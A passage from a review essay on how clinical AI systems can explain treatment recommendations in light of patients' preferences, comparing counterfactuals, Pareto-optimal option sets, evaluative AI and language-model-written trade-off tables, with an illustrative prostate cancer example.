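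The 39 nurses and physicians who completed the study compared these explanations with feature attribution and with rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then high risk". All three formats increased their trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, and feature attribution had the strongest effects. Nearly half of the participants preferred to see several formats together.

Brown and colleagues also measured influence, by asking participants to rank the five most important features before and after each explanation. They did not measure detection. All five cases were high-risk patients whom the model had correctly flagged, so there was no false alarm to catch. If a treatment system took the patient's preference weight as an input, the same search method could look for the smallest change in that weight that would alter the recommendation, but the study tested nothing like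 this.

Patients may find counterfactual explanations more satisfying than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study of diagnostic scenarios with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal explanations, which give the cause of a result, and mechanistic ones, which describe the process behind it. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were. Clinicians could therefore try these explanations with patients, but a patient can be satisfied with the explanation of a treatment that suits them badly.

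People's satisfaction with an explanation doesn't always match how well they understand the AI. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reviews studies with opposite results. In one, counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust without significantly improving people's ability to predict what the AI would do. In another, by Wang and Yin, they improved that ability without reliably making people more confident. The paper also suggests that people may find explanations that change just one factor too shallow. Patients might therefore dismiss an explanation such as "If function mattered more", even though it contains the most useful fact about the recommendation.

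The explanations doctors rate highly can also differ from the ones they give themselves. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, doctors often justified a diagnosis by ruling out other diagnoses, yet they gave low scores to explanations that did the same. A developer who relied only on ratings might therefore drop the comparison with other options, which clinicians need to check a recommendation against a patient's preferences.

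The more serious worry is that an explanation may persuade people to give up their own choice. *Imaginative Thought* describes experiments in which people made a choice and then learned that an AI system recommended a different option. The system's explanation was that, in previous cases, the outcome would have been worse with the option they had chosen. Between a third and nearly half of the participants switched to the recommended option. The corresponding causal explanation, that things had gone well because people chose the recommended option, did not seem to have this effect.

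The explanation there is that people often haven't thought through all the consequences of an option, and a counterfactual prompts them to do so. If that is right, some of those who switched may have made better decisions. But "worse" is a judgment about which outcomes matter. A man who is told that earlier patients would have done worse with monitoring may not realize that the system counted only cancer outcomes. It would be safer to say that with monitoring, those patients would have had slightly less cancer control and much better function.

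### Keeping every option that could be best

The formats so far compare two treatments, but patients often have more. Suppose the system scores five, with invented numbers for the three new ones:

| | Cancer control | Function | Best when the weight on cancer control is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.95 | 0.40 | Above 0.91 |
| Radiotherapy | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.74 to 0.91 |
| Focal treatment (of the tumor only) | 0.87 | 0.80 | Never |
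| Monitoring | 0.85 | 0.90 | Below 0.74 |
| Hormone therapy | 0.80 | 0.55 | Never |

A crossover display covers only the options in it, and adding radiotherapy changes the advice for some men. For a man whose weight is 0.85, surgery is better than monitoring because his weight is above the two-way crossover of 0.83, but radiotherapy is better than either.

Hormone therapy is worse than monitoring on both outcomes, so no weights could make it the best choice. *A multi-objective decision-making approach to the journal submission problem* defines an option as non-dominated, or Pareto-optimal, if improving on one objective would mean doing worse on another. The other four treatments meet this definition.

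Focal treatment is non-dominated, but at every weighting either monitoring or radiotherapy has a higher weighted sum. A man who insists on cancer control of at least 0.87, and then wants to keep as much function as possible, should still choose focal treatment. His preference includes a minimum, which no single weight can express. A display restricted to treatments that are best at some weight would leave out the right one for him, so it is safer to remove only treatments like hormone therapy, which are worse than another option in every respect.

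The journal paper also distinguishes two ways of using preferences. A person can specify them before the computer searches for the best option, or look at all the non-dominated options and then choose. The second way partly answers McDougall's objection to bringing in the patient's values late, because the computer hasn't ranked the options before the patient sees them.

Treatment often involves a series of decisions, such as monitoring a tumor for two years and operating only if it grows. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes the mathematical framework for such problems. Each action in each situation earns a separate number for each objective, instead of the single number used in an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and it has an expected total for each objective.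 Researchers usually look for all the policies that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

A patient's weights can be applied after the system has learned its policies. *Evolving Robust Policy Coverage Sets in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* uses a "scalarization function", which combines the list of rewards into one score according to the user's preferences. The weighted sum in the prostate example is the simplest function of this kind. A sepsis system built this way could learn policies for both survival and later independence, and the clinician could see how the recommended dose changed as the weight on independence increased.

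Finding all the non-dominated policies is hard. The AI Clinician has 750 states and 25 possible actions in each, which makes 25⁷⁵⁰ possible policies, so software has to use a good approximation.

*An Evolutionary Algorithm to Personalize Stool-Based Colorectal Cancer Screening* applies the approach to medicine. Its algorithm searches for screening policies that give the most health benefit for a given cost, and policymakers then choose among them. The benefit is measured in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Because this measure combines length and quality of life into one number, policymakers can choose a balance between cost and health, but not between length and quality of life. Options for an individual patient would have to show the two separately.

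These four papers are about computing options, and none of them shows whether a patient or clinician would understand the resulting set. Whoever designs the display also has to decide which weights are reasonable. If it covered only weights from 0.5 to 0.9, it would leave out surgery, even for a man who wanted cancer control above almost everything else.

### Evidence for and against the clinician's own idea

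In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that the user's hypotheses, rather than recommendations, should drive decision support. The clinician would suggest an option and the software would respond. In this approach, called evaluative AI, the software gives evidence for and against the possible answers and recommends none of them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) summarizes the usual approach as "recommend and defend": the system gives an answer and then explains why it is correct.

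In the prostate example, a urologist might start by telling the system that she is considering monitoring. It would reply:

- For monitoring: function is 0.90, compared with 0.40 after surgery.
- Against monitoring: cancer control is 0.85, compared with 0.95 after surgery.

She could then ask about surgery or radiotherapy. The numbers are the same as in the outcome table, but she has to state a view before seeing them, and she gets the evidence both for and against it.

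*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for diagnosing skin lesions. It shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis, measured by weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a finding's probability if the diagnosis is right divided by its probability if the diagnosis is wrong. For example, if 60 percent of melanomas and 20 percent of other lesions had an irregular border, that finding would be three times as likely with melanoma and would count as evidence for it, with a weight of about 1.1. A regular border, found in 40 percent of melanomas and 80 percent of other lesions, would be half as likely with melanoma and would count against it, with a weight of about −0.7.

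This measure doesn't carry over directly to treatment decisions. No finding can make monitoring the right choice regardless of the patient's priorities, whereas a melanoma diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the patient wants. Even sorting outcomes into "for" and "against" can require a value judgment. Regular tests reassure some men and frighten others, so the clinician may have to ask the patient whether they count for or against monitoring.

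Miller's framework includes evaluating trade-offs. He sees many existing tools, including contrastive explanations and feature importance, as ways to generate evidence for that evaluation. He also accepts that recommendations may still be the best approach for some tasks, such as making decisions at scale.

The proposal is psychologically plausible because people naturally compare competing hypotheses when they reason. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that evaluative AI did not improve decision-making performance in its experiment, and that participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. Rahdari and colleagues similarly saw clinicians scan a language model's output for one confirming cue. This superficial engagement suggests that displaying the opposing evidence will not by itself make people weigh it.

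*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation, but argues that the effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are fairly high and there is time to explore the options. A man with low-risk prostate cancer usually has that time, but a patient with an embolism may not. The experiment measured performance, so it also doesn't show whether stating a view first would help clinicians take account of a patient's preferences, which they have to learn from the patient.

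### Fitting the trade-off into a consultation

A table comparing five treatments on eight outcomes, as many as in the urology study by Tentori and colleagues, would contain 40 numbers. Few patients could absorb that in an ordinary appointment. Removing dominated treatments and dropping outcomes on which the treatments hardly differ both help a little. For example, if all five treatments took about the same time, the table could omit duration.

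Both steps are safe only if the people trimming the information consider which patients it might matter to. A two-week difference in recovery may look negligible to a developer but decide the choice for a man who is looking after his wife. One solution is to ask what matters to the patient before choosing which columns to show. Another is to start with the two treatments that differ most and go into detail only if the patient finds the choice difficult. For example, a man who says straight away that he would never risk incontinence doesn't need to see the other 38 numbers.

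The wording can also push patients toward an option. *Imaginative Thought* describes a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which people told that a program will save 200 tend not to think of the 400 who will die. "Cancer controlled in 95 of 100 men" and "cancer not controlled in 5 of 100" also describe one result in two ways. Giving both numbers for every treatment makes the display longer but reduces this risk.

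### Trade-off tables written by language models

A language model can produce any of these displays on request, including a table that had no influence on its recommendation. In Basu's small test, having GPT-5.2 score each option on several criteria barely changed how its advice responded to patients' values, so asking for a table does not guarantee that the model will use it to reach its recommendation.

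A recommendation that contradicts the table is easier to catch than a wrong score in the table. If the scores are right and the patient's weight is 0.6, but the model recommends surgery, the clinician can do the sum herself and find that monitoring scores higher. If the model instead wrongly gives 0.70 for function after surgery, the arithmetic may still be correct, but the crossover would drop to 0.67, and a man with a weight of 0.7 would seem to be better off with surgery. The clinician could find this mistake only by checking the 0.70 against an independent source.

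The remedy is to use the language model only to put the result into words. A validated risk calculator could predict the outcomes, the patient could say how much each one matters to him, and ordinary software could rank the options. The recommendation would then always follow from the table. This works only for outcomes that someone has measured well enough to forecast, which may exclude some of the things a patient cares about most.

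A clinician can use a table with correct numbers to choose a treatment without the model, even if the model didn't use the table to reach its answer. This is the main practical advantage of these formats over a written rationale, which may give her nothing to recalculate.

### The formats compared

The table below compares the formats on the four things a preference check requires. "Prompts" means the format gives the clinician something specific to ask the patient, because only the patient can supply his weights. An outcome table with the crossover printed beneath it covers most of what the clinician needs from the software. The evidence in the last column all concerns other tasks or measures, because none of these studies had clinicians look for recommendations that conflicted with a patient's stated priorities.

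| Format | Patient's weights | Outcomes of each option | System's weights | Comparison | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | No | No | No | No | Moderate: raised acceptance in some studies, no protection from wrong advice |
| Highlighted passages | Only if in the notes | No | No | No | Weak: mostly opinions |
| Similar patients | No | Partly | No | No | Moderate: helped laypeople when the AI was right, harmed them when it was wrong |
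| Written rationale | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Moderate: as above, with larger effects |
| Outcome table | Prompts | Yes | None used | By hand | Moderate: decision aid trials, as part of a package |
| Recommendation with weights | No | No | Yes | Needs outcomes | Weak: interviews about what doctors want |
| Reward decomposition | No | Yes, if unweighted scores are shown | Yes, if unweighted scores are shown | By hand | Moderate: better understanding, in games |
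| Crossover weight | Prompts | No | No | Yes | None: arithmetic only |
| Contrastive explanation | Prompts, if about weights | No | Direction only | Partly | Mixed: satisfaction, understanding and persuasion |
| Set of options | Prompts | Yes | None used | Yes, if ranges are shown | None: modeling only |
| Evidence for and against | Prompts | Yes | None used | By hand | Weak: no gain in one experiment |
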